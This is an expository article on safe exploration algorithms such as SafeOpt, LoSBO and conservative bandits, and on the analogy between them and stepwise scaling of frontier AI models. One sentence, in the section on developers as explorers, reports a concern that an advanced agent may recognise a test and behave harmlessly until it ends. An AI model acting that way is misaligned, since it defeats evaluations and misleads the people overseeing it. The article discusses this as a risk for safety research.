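# Safe exploration algorithms as models for scaling AI capability in steps

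## What is safe exploration, and why compare AI scaling with it?

Safe exploration is the problem of learning about an unknown system by trying things while keeping every trial, or the total harm, within a safety limit. It arises when some dangers can be discovered only through trials that may themselves cause harm. An engineer tuning a flying robot does not know in advance which settings will crash it, and a doctor raising the dose of a new drug does not know at what dose it becomes toxic. Both usually start with something that works, change it a little, and use the result to decide how much further to go. Researchers in machine learning and control engineering have turned this approach into algorithms, and have proved for some of them that, with high probability, no trial will be dangerous.

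The companies that build the most capable AI models also advance by trials. They train a model, test it, release it if the results are good enough, and train a stronger one. Nobody can be sure how dangerous the stronger model is before it exists. Comparing the two only as ways to "start small and be careful" would tell us little, because that describes almost any cautious activity. The algorithms allow a more exact comparison because each has a guarantee that holds under specific conditions, and we can ask whether AI development meets them.

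### The formal picture

Let x be an option the explorer could try, such as a machine setting, a dose, or a policy (the rule by which a robot picks its actions). The safety function f(x), which the explorer doesn't know, measures how safe x is, and higher values are safer. The safety threshold h is the lowest acceptable value of f(x), and the safety margin at x is the gap between f(x) and h. The explorer learns about f only by trying options and taking measurements. The measurements are noisy, so a reading of 9 may mean a true value of 8 or 10. The explorer also needs a seed set, a few options it already knows to be safe, because otherwise its first trial could be unsafe.

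*Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques*, a survey by Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez (2021), distinguishes safety constraints from practical requirements. An option that misses a practical requirement has no serious consequences, but one that breaks a safety constraint can wreck the equipment or kill someone. They limit how many failures the explorer is allowed, and many algorithms set that limit to zero. They also note that a failure sometimes destroys the measurement, so the explorer learns that it crossed the safety threshold but not by how much.

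An explorer can avoid violations by staying in the seed set forever, but it also needs to learn enough to make progress, and these two aims conflict. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, require every intermediate policy to be safe as well as the final one, but they add that a very small safe region is practically meaningless, because a robot confined to it cannot accomplish any task. The best option may also lie outside the seed set, and an explorer that always pursued the best immediate result would have no particular reason to find out where else it could safely go. For that reason *ActSafe* (2024), an algorithm for agents that learn from rewards, spends a fixed number of early episodes enlarging the safe set before pursuing the reward.

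### Why some assumption is unavoidable

So far, the explorer has no basis for leaving the seed set, even if it has measured every option there perfectly. For any untested option, one possible safety function fits all the measurements and makes that option safe, while another fits them equally well and makes it disastrous. More data from the seed set will never separate the two, so the explorer needs an assumption about f.

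The usual assumption is Lipschitz continuity. The function f is Lipschitz continuous with constant L if, for every pair of options x and y,

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L·d(x,y),

where d(x,y) is the distance between them. The Lipschitz constant L is thus an upper bound on how fast safety can change per unit of distance.

For example, an explorer might be tuning a machine with a single dial, a safety threshold of 5 and a Lipschitz constant L of 2. The explorer tries setting 10 and measures a safety of 9, which leaves a margin of 4. Safety can be no lower than 7 at setting 11 and no lower than 5 at setting 12, which is just acceptable. The explorer can therefore certify every setting from 10 to 12 with one measurement, a distance equal to the margin divided by L. Safety at setting 13 might be as low as 3, so the explorer can't try it yet, even though it may be safe. If the explorer next tries setting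 12 and measures 8, the certified range extends to 13.5. If the measurement is 5.5, the range extends only to 12.25. The permitted steps get shorter as the margin shrinks, and the explorer doesn't need to know in advance where the unsafe settings begin.

To allow for noise, the explorer replaces the reading with the lower end of its confidence interval. Under the rule Kim and colleagues give, an option x counts as safe if some option x′ in the safe set satisfies l(x′) − L·d(x′,x) ≥ h, where l(x′) is that lower end. If the reading of 9 at setting 10 could be too high by 1, the first range stops at 11.5 instead of 12. SafeOpt, the best-known algorithm of this kind, builds on this rule.

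According to *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), the Lipschitz-based methods need a numerical upper bound on L. A vague belief that safety changes smoothly is not enough. If the machine's true constant were 4, setting 12 could have a safety of 1, and the explorer would still have certified it.

Yang and colleagues argue that safe exploration requires continuity. They represent the explorer's knowledge as an uncertain model, which lists every outcome still possible for each action. An action is admissible only if all its listed outcomes stay inside the safe zone. They prove that once the zone is as large as the current model permits, it can grow only if the explorer rules out some listed outcome of an action outside the zone. Since all the data come from inside, the explorer must use them to infer something about actions outside, and Yang and colleagues conclude that this requires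 some form of continuity. They argue this last step informally rather than prove it, and the inference could conceivably rest on something else, such as a physical theory of the machine. Even with a good basis for inference, their procedure ends at an equilibrium where neither the zone nor the model can improve, and safe options may remain outside the zone. In particular, the explorer usually cannot reach a safe region on the far side of a dangerous gap.

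The assumption can also be false. *SCOPE* (2022), a method for tuning computer systems while they run, does not assume Lipschitz continuity because a computer's power use can change dramatically from one second to the next. It relies instead on an operator that preserves locality, so it still depends partly on nearness.

### From the exploring agent to the exploring developer

Kim and colleagues trace the early work to evolutionary algorithms, which search for good solutions by combining and mutating earlier ones. In 2009 Kaji and colleagues made such an algorithm avoid risky trials by assuming that an untested candidate was as safe or unsafe as the nearest tested one. This assumption links tested and untested points more crudely than a Lipschitz constant, but serves the same purpose. By 2015 there was enough work on safety in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error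 from rewards, for García and Fernández to publish a survey of it. The subject applies naturally to robotics, and *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) took up the automatic tuning of robots' parameters. An agent can crash harmlessly in a faithful simulator, but Yang and colleagues point out that robots and self-driving cars rarely have one.

The problem joined the AI safety agenda the same year, when *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) listed safe exploration among five research problems about accidents in machine learning. The paper's running example is an office cleaning robot, which should experiment with ways of mopping but never put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Common exploration methods don't distinguish safe experiments from dangerous ones. Some pick actions at random, and others treat anything untried as promising. More sophisticated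 methods could be worse, because an agent that sticks to a bad plan for a long time may do more damage than one that acts at random.

Engineers often hard-code rules to avoid catastrophes, such as making a robot helicopter climb whenever it comes too near the ground. Amodei and colleagues observe that this works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them in advance, which is unlikely for an agent that runs a power grid. They discuss alternatives, including bounded exploration, which lets the agent act freely inside a region where even the worst action is recoverable. For example, a quadcopter can explore high above the ground, where there is time to rescue it. They thought safe exploration was arguably the most studied of their five problems, and *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) still counts it among the most studied in AI safety.

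In all of this work, the explorer is an AI agent, and the options are its actions or policies. In frontier AI scaling, the explorer is the developer, and the option it tries is the next model. Dario Amodei, first author of the 2016 paper, is now chief executive of Anthropic, one such developer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that developers must slow the growth of capabilities so that risk prevention has time to keep up.

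A robot may try hundreds of settings in an afternoon, while an AI developer trains only a handful of major models in a year and so has few measurements to learn from. Trying a model is also a long process that includes training, internal use, testing and release, and harm could occur at any of these stages. Unlike a setting on a dial, a model may also react to being measured. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, warns that an advanced agent may recognise a test and behave harmlessly until it ends, and that testing for the gravest risks in a real environment could itself do irreversible harm.

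A developer may not be able to avoid the danger by thinking harder before it builds. *You can't skip exploration*, an essay that extends the idea of exploration from AI agents to institutions and whole societies, argues that even a reasoner far faster and better informed than any human would need experiments to discover details it did not already know. Better reasoning would help it choose more informative experiments. The essay allows one exception, a perfect simulation of the domain, but AI developers have no such simulation for a model they have not yet trained.

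### What scaling in steps means

A developer scales in steps if it trains a series of increasingly capable models, tests each one, and uses the results to help decide whether to continue and how far to go. The step is the distance between the most capable model tested so far and the next one. To quantify this distance, the developer needs a scale coordinate, such as the computation used in training, a capability index, or pretraining loss, which measures how badly a base model (one not yet trained as an assistant or agent) predicts unseen text.

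OpenAI recently published such a series in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). It covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, with loss measured on the same held-out text from OpenAI's codebase. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes using the metric to compare developers and inform shared safety standards, and he hopes the figures will help build a scientific basis for pacing the field. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

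That acceleration does not by itself mean larger steps, since a developer could cover the same distance in many small steps taken quickly. The Lipschitz condition limits how much safety can change between one model and the next, regardless of the time between them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, similarly assumes that capabilities grow without large jumps relative to computation, research effort and data, but does not assume this relative to calendar time. The time between models still matters because testing takes time.

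### Who has drawn the comparison

Nobody appears to have worked out the comparison between safe exploration and AI scaling in detail. It rests mostly on shared structure. Both involve an unknown safety function, start from a point with a good record, and expand to new options by relying on their resemblance to old ones. The most explicit version is in a position paper by Osogami, a researcher at IBM, who describes gradually enlarging a set of acceptable AI systems as "similar in spirit to safe exploration" in reinforcement learning and cites SafeOpt.

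Osogami supposes an unknown safety function and assumes that it is Lipschitz continuous, because he argues that nothing can be done without some assumption about the function. He chooses units of distance that make L equal to 1. A system is "acceptable" if it meets the threshold and "strongly acceptable" if everything within a distance ε of it is acceptable too. In his example, distance is the difference in the base-10 logarithm of training computation, and ε is 1, so a step may be tenfold. If all models trained with up to 10²⁴ operations are strongly acceptable, then models trained with up to 10²⁵ are acceptable. Developers may use one of those for a while, and if it behaves well enough, they add it to the strongly acceptable set, which allows the next tenfold step. The figures are only an illustration, and Osogami himself estimates that training Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024,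 had already taken about 4 × 10²⁵ operations.

This scheme has a gap in its evidence. Osogami suggests treating a system as strongly acceptable if it shows no symptoms of unacceptable behaviour for a certain period. A clean record is evidence that the system is above the threshold, but it gives little indication of how far above, and the size of the next step depends entirely on that margin. The explorer in the dial example would have the same problem if they knew that setting 10 had not broken the machine but had never seen the reading of 9.

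Osogami does not want regulators to rely on training computation alone. Much of an agent's ability to reason and plan comes from computation it uses while running, and new techniques can produce the same capabilities from far less training. He proposes limiting how many actions an agent may take in a row without a human, and allowing sequences of length T once those of length T − 1 have a good enough record. He also concedes that a mathematical guarantee does not always make a system safe in the real world, because its assumptions may miss part of how the system works.

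*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) presents a related model in which the user is the explorer. Users decide which tasks to delegate to an AI system, and they learn about its reliability only on those tasks. Here scaling changes the function that users are exploring. A new model may have become reliable at tasks that cautious users still avoid, and they will not find out. When the system improves at the edge of what they already delegate, users can learn something about neighbouring tasks and may be able to enlarge the safe set. They don't benefit from improvements far from that edge until they deliberately try tasks further out.

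## How does safe Bayesian optimization enlarge a region known to be safe?

Bayesian optimization is a method for finding the best setting of a system when each trial takes a lot of time or resources. After each trial, the explorer updates a statistical model of the unknown function and uses it to choose the next trial. Safe Bayesian optimization adds the condition that no trial's result may fall below the safety threshold. In the dial example, the explorer used one reading at a time to extend the safe range. A statistical model instead combines all the readings so far, which gives tighter bounds on f and shows where another reading would be most informative.

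*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos et al., 2015) introduced SafeOpt, on which many later algorithms build. SafeOpt tries to maximize a function f and must also keep that same function above a threshold h. One of the paper's applications is electrical stimulation of the spinal cord after an injury, where a good electrode configuration produces strong activity in the leg muscles and a bad one is often painful.

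### Gaussian processes

SafeOpt models f with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of options are jointly normal. The user supplies a kernel k(x,x′), which specifies how strongly the values at x and x′ vary together. Under most kernels, this covariance falls as x and x′ get farther apart, and a parameter called the length-scale controls how quickly.

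If the model starts from a mean of zero, the readings change its mean and variance at an option x to

μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹y

σ²(x) = k(x,x) − k(x)ᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹k(x).

The vector y contains the readings, K contains the covariances among the tested options, k(x) contains the covariances between x and each tested option, s² is the noise variance, and I is the identity matrix. The mean μ(x) estimates f(x), and the standard deviation σ(x) measures the uncertainty of that estimate.

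Suppose the variance before any trial is 1, the safety threshold is 0, and the explorer has taken one noiseless reading of 2. A nearby option whose value has a correlation of 0.9 with the tested one then has a mean of 1.8 and a standard deviation of 0.44. A more distant option with a correlation of 0.5 has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.87. If the explorer sets the lower bound two standard deviations below the mean, the nearby option counts as safe because its lower bound is 0.93. The distant option doesn't count as safe because its lower bound is −0.73, even though its mean is above the threshold. The kernel therefore contains a smoothness assumption separate from any Lipschitz constant.

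### How SafeOpt chooses a trial

SafeOpt works on a finite set of options. Before each trial, it computes an interval μ(x) ± β·σ(x) for every option x, where β is the number of standard deviations to allow. It intersects this interval with the earlier ones for the same option, so the bounds never loosen. The intersection has a lower bound l(x), an upper bound u(x) and a width u(x) − l(x).

SafeOpt enlarges the safe set by the Lipschitz rule from the dial example, adding x′ if l(x) − L·d(x,x′) ≥ h for some x already in the set. It then chooses what to test from two kinds of safe options, expanders and maximizers. An expander is a safe option whose measurement could enlarge the safe set. SafeOpt identifies expanders by applying the same rule with the upper bound in place of the lower bound, checking whether u(x) − L·d(x,x′) ≥ h for some x′ outside the safe set. A maximizer is a safe option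 that could still be the best, because its upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound in the safe set. SafeOpt tests the expander or maximizer with the widest interval.

The safe set may stay the same for several trials while the intervals shrink, then grow once the evidence is strong enough. The algorithm runs no further trials of options that are neither expanders nor maximizers, however uncertain their values are.

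A simpler rule is to test the safe option with the highest upper bound. Sui and colleagues compared this rule with SafeOpt on 100 random functions, with 100 starting points for each. The simpler rule sometimes got stuck at a local optimum because it skipped barely acceptable options at the edge of the safe set, and testing them was necessary to expand the set. On average, SafeOpt came closer to the best safely reachable value.

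Another experiment tested film recommendations, with the average rating as the safety threshold. For a user who had given *Return of the Jedi* the top rating, SafeOpt's first four recommendations all scored above the threshold. An algorithm with no safety rule fell below it on its fourth recommendation, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*. Across all users, SafeOpt made unsafe recommendations, but very rarely.

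### What the theorem guarantees

The safety theorem for SafeOpt has five conditions:

- f is Lipschitz continuous, and the explorer knows the constant L.
- f has a squared norm of at most B in the function space that belongs to the kernel, and the explorer knows B.
- The noise has an average of zero, whatever has happened before, and never exceeds a known size.
- The seed set contains at least one option, and all its options are safe.
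- At trial t, the explorer uses β² = 2B + 300·γₜ·log³(t/δ), where δ is the acceptable probability of failure and γₜ is the most information that t readings could give about f.

Every kernel defines a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). Its members are weighted sums of copies of the kernel centred on different options, f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢk(x,xᵢ), and limits of such sums. The squared norm of such a sum is ΣᵢΣⱼ αᵢαⱼk(xᵢ,xⱼ). The norm is large if f takes large values or varies sharply between options that are similar under the kernel. It is thus a second measure of how smooth f is, but is much harder to interpret than a slope.

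Under these conditions, two things hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. Every trial is safe, and after a finite number of trials the explorer can name an option whose value is within ε of the best that is safely reachable. The sufficient number of trials is the smallest t for which

t/(β²γₜ) ≥ C·(N + 1)/ε²,

where N is the number of options that an explorer with perfect measurements could certify, and C depends only on the noise. Exploration therefore takes longer if there is more to reach or if the explorer wants a more exact answer.

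The probability applies to the whole series of trials, so with δ = 0.01, at most one complete run in a hundred should contain an unsafe trial. Because f is fixed, only the noise is random, and the guarantee holds for each function that meets the conditions, not just on average over many functions.

The "safely reachable" options are those the explorer could certify by expanding step by step from the seed set. If it knew f to within ε everywhere in the seed set, it could certify every x′ for which f(x) − ε − L·d(x,x′) ≥ h for some x in that set. It could then learn f on those options too, and repeat until no new options qualified. The theorem concerns the best option in the final set, which excludes any option separated from the seed set by unsafe ones. Some later methods, such as GoSafe, use a backup controller to search more widely.

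### A worked example

Let f(x) = 1 − 0.25x and h = 0, so options become unsafe beyond x = 4. The explorer is given only that 0 is safe and that L = 0.5, which is twice the true slope. Suppose there is no noise and the explorer always moves to the farthest certified option, a simpler rule than SafeOpt's.

At 0 the safety margin is 1, so the explorer can move 1/0.5 = 2 units. At 2 the margin is 0.5, which allows a step of 1, and at 3 it is 0.25, which allows a step of 0.5. The explorer's positions are 0, 2, 3, 3.5, 3.75 and so on. Each step covers half the remaining distance to 4, so the explorer approaches 4 without crossing it.

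Each step covers a fraction of the remaining distance equal to the true slope divided by L. If the explorer knew the true slope of 0.25, it would reach 4 in one step. Setting L too high slows exploration. With L = 1, the explorer would cover only a quarter of the remaining distance each time, moving to 1, 1.75 and 2.31. Setting L too low can make even the first step unsafe. With L = 0.2, that step would take the explorer to 5, where f is −0.25.

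Now suppose that the lower bound always lies 0.1 below the true value. The positions become 0, 1.8, 2.7, 3.15 and so on, and expansion stops at 3.6 because the true safety there is 0.1 and the lower bound is 0, which leaves no margin. The options between 3.6 and 4 are safe, but the explorer can't certify them unless it measures more precisely.

The spacing of the options also limits how far the explorer can go. If they came only in multiples of 0.5, the noiseless explorer would stop at 3.5, because from there it could certify nothing beyond 3.75. If they came in multiples of 3, it could never leave 0. All of this assumes that f has no jumps. A sudden drop just after 3 would make the step to 3.5 unsafe, and the explorer could not have predicted it from the earlier readings.

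### Tuning a quadrotor

*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2015) describes the first use of SafeOpt on a real robot, a small four-rotor drone. Each option was a pair of controller gains, which determine how strongly the drone reacts to errors in its position and velocity. The grid had 10,000 pairs, including some that would certainly have crashed the drone. The seed set was a single pair with which the drone flew badly but stably. In each trial, the drone had five seconds of flight to move one metre.

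A controller counted as safe if it performed not much worse than the initial one. The safety threshold had to be somewhat below the initial controller's performance, because otherwise the starting margin would have been zero and the algorithm could not have certified any neighbouring pair as safe.

In 30 flights the algorithm found a much better pair of gains without trying an unsafe one. It first tested pairs close to the initial one, then spread out its trials to enlarge the safe set, and finally concentrated on the best region. Ordinary Bayesian optimization would have started with the pair the model was most uncertain about, and that pair makes the drone unstable.

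However, the flights did not meet the theorem's conditions. Berkenkamp and colleagues left out the Lipschitz constant because they saw it as one more parameter to tune, and treated a pair as safe if the Gaussian process's own lower bound was above the threshold. They also fixed β at 2. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, by the same three researchers, shows that the algorithm can drop the Lipschitz constant and keep the safety guarantee if β still follows from a valid norm bound, although they can no longer prove that it explores everything it could safely reach. Fixing β is a bigger departure from the theorem because, by their account, a constant β roughly limits the probability of failure in each trial instead of over the whole series.

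The later paper also allows several safety functions, separate from performance. In one experiment, the researchers used the algorithm to reduce the drone's tracking error and again defined safety by performance alone. The algorithm moved towards increasingly aggressive controllers, which tracked the target well but amplified measurement noise, and the drone had a serious crash. The main problem was the use of tracking error to measure safety, not the Gaussian process. The researchers then added a limit of 0.5 radians per second on angular velocity, since a drone that oscillates around its target turns quickly. With this second safety function, the algorithm stopped expanding the safe region before it violated either limit.

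### The norm-bound problem

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues found in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that every implementation they knew of had replaced the proven β with a heuristic value, such as 2, 3 or 4, which voids the safety guarantee. These heuristics may work well in practice, but SafeOpt is meant for cases where even one failure is unacceptable, so the user can't try several values of β to see which are safe.

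The original formula is hard to use because it is so cautious. If f has a prior variance of 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and δ is 1 per cent, its second term alone makes β about 260 on the first trial. With intervals that wide, the explorer would never leave the seed set. Newer theory gives a much smaller value,

β = ‖f‖ + (R/√λ)·√(2 ln(det(I + K/λ)/δ)),

where ‖f‖ is the norm of f, R describes the size of the noise, and λ is the noise variance in the model. Fiedler and colleagues put this formula into SafeOpt and called the result Real-β-SafeOpt. It is practical to compute, but the user still has to supply an upper bound on the norm.

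They first tested how often the heuristic intervals fail by generating 100 random functions with a norm of 10 and drawing 10,000 noisy data sets from each. With β = 2, the intervals failed to contain the whole function for an average of 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets. The standard deviation across functions was 3,882, so the heuristic failed far more often on some functions than on others.

They then ran the complete algorithms, again 10,000 times on each of 100 functions with a norm of 10, with 20 trials per run. They set each safety threshold slightly below the function's average value, so that only part of the range was safe, and gave the algorithms a Lipschitz constant 10 per cent above the steepest computed slope. All figures are percentages. Performance is the value of the algorithm's final recommendation, measured from the threshold and relative to the best possible.

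| Version | Runs that never got started | Runs with an unsafe trial | Unsafe runs on the worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.93 | 3.95 | 28.62 | 88.75 |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, norm bound 2.5 (too low) | 3.16 | 0.86 | 13.38 | 88.76 |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, norm bound 10 (correct) | 30.40 | 0 | 0 | 82.45 |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, norm bound 20 (too high) | 68.34 | 0 | 0 | 76.69 |
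| LoSBO | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 90.90 |

The theorem limits the probability of an unsafe run to δ, here 1 per cent, for each function. With a norm bound of 2.5, fewer than 1 per cent of runs were unsafe overall, but on the worst function the rate was over 13 per cent. A user with a single real system cannot know whether it resembles the average function or the worst.

The table also shows why users can't simply choose a very high norm bound. Even the correct bound kept nearly a third of the runs from starting, and doubling it kept more than two thirds from starting. It is often reasonable to assume that f has some finite norm, but SafeOpt needs a specific number, and it isn't clear what a cautious value would be. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of the norm and found none that would let an engineer derive a bound from realistic knowledge of a machine.

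Their alternative is Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization, or LoSBO. It removes the Gaussian process from the safety rule and replaces it with a known limit E on the size of the noise. After a reading y at x, an option x′ becomes safe if

y − E − L·d(x,x′) ≥ h.

The proof takes one line. The true value f(x) is at least y − E, and f can fall by at most L·d(x,x′) between x and x′, so f(x′) is at least h. If L and E are correct, safety is certain, not just highly probable. The Gaussian process only helps choose which safe option to test, so a bad model can make the search inefficient but not unsafe. When both algorithms were given a length-scale four times too long, Real-β-SafeOpt made unsafe trials, but LoSBO's safety does not depend on the length-scale.

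LoSBO performed best in these tests, but there is no proof that it will explore everything reachable. It also had an advantage a real user would lack, because the researchers had calculated L from the functions themselves. Fiedler and colleagues argue that engineers can at least reason about L, since it is a limit on how sensitive a system is to a change in its settings. Methods exist for estimating L from data, but the measurements they need would already have to be safe.

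The same proof works with another continuous, increasing function of distance in place of L·d(x,x′), as long as that function is zero at distance zero. This lets f change very steeply over short distances but still rules out jumps.

SafeOpt and LoSBO both need a finite grid of options, which becomes impractical beyond about three dimensions. Fiedler and colleagues also propose LoS-GP-UCB, a version that needs no grid, and tested it in up to ten dimensions. They suspect that SafeOpt-type algorithms, as used in practice, produce cautious behaviour rather than the strict safety the theorems describe.

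### Estimating the norm from data

A follow-up paper, *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), concludes that nobody can currently ensure the practical safety of SafeOpt-type algorithms that rely on a norm bound. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026) explains that estimating the norm from a finite set of readings generally provides only a lower limit, not the upper bound these algorithms need. The explorer can calculate the smallest norm of any function that passes through the readings. The true function f also passes through them, so its norm is at least that large, but it may be far larger if f has a sharp spike between two readings.

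The Lipschitz constant L has the same problem. The steepest slope between any two readings is a lower bound on L, but the readings give no upper bound. Similarly, a developer who has seen safety change gently over a dozen models can't rule out a steeper change later.

Wenzel and colleagues try to get around this by extrapolation. The smallest norm compatible with the readings rises towards the true norm as the readings become denser, and for certain common kernels and sufficiently smooth functions, theory describes how fast it converges. They fit this convergence curve to results from increasingly dense samples and estimate its limit. One of their two algorithms estimates the norm itself and the other an upper bound. In the 16 test cases where they could calculate the true norm, both came within about half a per cent of it. In one case the upper bound was slightly too low, at 4.49873 against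 a true value of 4.49880. This illustrates their caveat that applying the theory to finite samples is partly heuristic, because the theory is exact only in the limit.

The larger obstacle for safe exploration is that the paper's method needs noiseless readings from a dense grid covering the whole range, and an explorer that could take all of them safely would not need a safe set. The paper uses up to 513 grid points in one dimension and 6,561 in two. Engineers can collect such readings when they can already compute a controller offline and want an approximation that takes little compute to run, which is one of the uses the paper demonstrates.

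Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, estimate the norm during exploration from noisy readings inside the safe set. At each trial, they generate 1,000 random functions that fit the readings so far and calculate the norm of each. They discard a limited number of the largest norms and use the largest that remains as the bound. As readings accumulate, the random functions can differ less from f, and the bound gets tighter. The bound removes the need for a separate Lipschitz constant, because it also limits how much f can change between two options.

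With the settings in their experiments, their theorem guarantees with 99 per cent confidence that all trials are safe with a probability of at least 89 per cent. Their estimate of the norm fell below the true value for two of the 200 functions they checked. In another test, where the true norm was 5, SafeOpt made unsafe trials when given a bound of 1 and failed to find the optimum in time when given a bound of 25, while their algorithm stayed safe and found the optimum. Their algorithm also tuned the controller of a real pendulum in 30 trials, all safe.

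Instead of requiring a known norm bound, the theorem assumes that the norm of the true function behaves like one more random draw from the distribution that produced the norms of the generated functions. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can sample from the distribution that real functions come from, so generating the functions imposes a prior belief about f. If the real system is rougher than the generated functions, the 89 per cent guarantee no longer follows.

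They also expect f to be roughest where it is unsafe. In their example, a system's state is multiplied by a number a at every time step. The state slowly settles down with a = 0.9999 and grows without limit with a = 1.0001, so a tiny change in a can make a safe system unsafe. They therefore estimate separate norms for small regions around the tested options, which allows faster exploration where f is smooth and makes problems with more dimensions manageable. But near the edge of the safe set, almost all the readings come from the smoother side, so an estimate based on them could be too low where accuracy matters most.

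## What do conservative bandits and constrained reinforcement learning guarantee?

SafeOpt and its successors are designed to keep every trial safe, which requires a known limit on how steep or rough the safety function can be. Other algorithms allow some bad trials but limit the total or average harm. Some of these don't assume smoothness or expand outwards from a safe region. They rely on a limit to how much harm one trial can do.

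### Conservative bandits

In a multi-armed bandit problem, the explorer repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and receives a random reward. Researchers usually judge the explorer by its regret, the reward it loses compared with always playing the best arm. A standard bandit algorithm experiments widely at first, which keeps regret low in the long run but can lose a lot of reward early on. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) describes a company that wants to test new versions of its website without letting revenue fall more than 10 per cent below its current level at any time.

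The existing website is the default arm, with a known expected reward r₀, and there are K alternatives. All expected rewards lie between 0 and 1. After every round t, the company's choices so far must satisfy

r(1) + r(2) + … + r(t) ≥ (1 − α)·r₀·t,

where r(i) is the expected reward of the arm it played in round i, and α is the fraction it is willing to lose. The budget is the amount by which the left side exceeds the right.

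Suppose r₀ is 0.5 and α is 0.1. Each round on the default arm earns 0.5 and raises the requirement by 0.45, which adds 0.05 to the budget. A trial of a new arm that earns nothing still raises the requirement by 0.45, so the company needs nine default rounds to build up enough budget for it. Those nine rounds earn 4.5, which is exactly what the constraint requires after ten rounds.

Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, applies this accounting to a standard method that always plays the arm with the highest upper confidence bound (UCB). In each round it does the following:

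1. It computes a confidence interval for the expected reward of each alternative.
2. It takes the arm with the highest upper bound as its candidate.
3. It calculates the lowest budget that the intervals allow if it plays the candidate.
4. It plays the candidate if that budget is at least zero, and otherwise plays the default.

An untried arm has a lower bound of 0, so in the example the first experiment takes place in round 10. When more observations raise an arm's lower bound, the algorithm revalues all its earlier plays of that arm, which frees up budget. Raising the bound can take a long time if rewards are noisy. With four alternatives, a 1 per cent probability of failure, noise with a standard deviation of 1 and the simplest interval in the paper, an arm with a true mean of 0.6 needs about 110 plays before its lower bound rises above 0.

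Over n rounds, ordinary UCB has regret of order √(nKΛ), where Λ grows no faster than logarithmically with n. Conservative UCB adds a term of order KΛ/(αr₀). A simpler strategy, BudgetFirst, plays only the default until it has built up enough slack to cover UCB's worst-case regret, then switches to UCB. Its worst-case regret is higher than UCB's by a factor of order 1/(αr₀), which is 20 in the example, however long it runs, whereas Conservative UCB's added term becomes small relative to its total regret as n grows. Wu and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do much better than Conservative UCB in the worst case, even if the constraint applies only at the end of the last round.

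*Conservative Dueling Bandits* (2026) applies such a constraint to preference learning, where the explorer learns from which of two items someone prefers. In one test, an unconstrained algorithm stayed below the required total for about the first 190 rounds. The conservative version never fell below it, but had 2.69 times the regret. Always choosing the baseline was also safe, but had 2.47 times the regret of the conservative version.

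Conservative UCB does not assume that similar arms have similar rewards, or even that there is a way to measure similarity between arms. Once the budget is large enough, the company may try a website completely unlike the present one. The algorithm instead needs a minimum reward for a single trial, which is zero here. If a trial could lose 10 units, the company would need 209 default rounds to build up enough budget for it. A sudden drop in reward between two similar websites would not change the number of rounds needed, provided the reward did not fall below the minimum.

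The calculation fails when a trial can end all future earnings. In the example, nine default rounds offset one round without income, so 9,000 offset 1,000. If a failed trial then closes the company permanently, its total earnings fall below the requirement after 1,000 more rounds. A longer record of safe rounds would delay the shortfall but not prevent it.

Even for ordinary losses, the constraint applies to expected rewards, and a company that needs cash may care more about the rewards it actually receives. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) therefore applies the constraint to the rewards received. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) uses a stricter rule under which the expected reward in every round must be at least (1 − α) times the baseline, so the explorer can't save up a budget. In the example, the company could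 try an arm only if it already knew that the arm would earn at least 0.45 on average. When every trial must be acceptable, the explorer again needs an assumption that links tried options to untried ones. This paper assumes that reward is a linear function of an action's known features, so trying one action gives information about others.

*Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) notes that, even with linear rewards, data from a baseline policy may give good estimates only in the limited directions that the policy has covered. For example, a company that has varied its prices but never its page layout can't learn how layout matters from that data, however many years it covers.

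### Limits on expected cost

In reinforcement learning, an action also changes the situation in which the agent acts next. A Markov decision process (MDP) describes such a problem by its states, its actions, and the probabilities of moving between states. A baseline constraint is harder to apply in this setting. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that policies with acceptable long-run averages may still perform poorly over the steps the agent has actually taken, depending on its starting state and the transitions that followed.

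Researchers more often use a constrained MDP, in which each move has a cost as well as a reward. The expected total cost of a policy π is

J(π) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …],

where cₜ is the cost at step t and the discount factor γ, slightly below 1, gives later costs less weight. A policy is acceptable if J(π) is at most a limit D, and the agent looks for the acceptable policy with the highest expected reward.

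Many methods for this problem guarantee only that the final policy will meet the limit. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduced CPO, an algorithm designed so that every policy during training meets it, at least approximately. CPO can train neural networks, for which a grid of options like SafeOpt's would be far too large.

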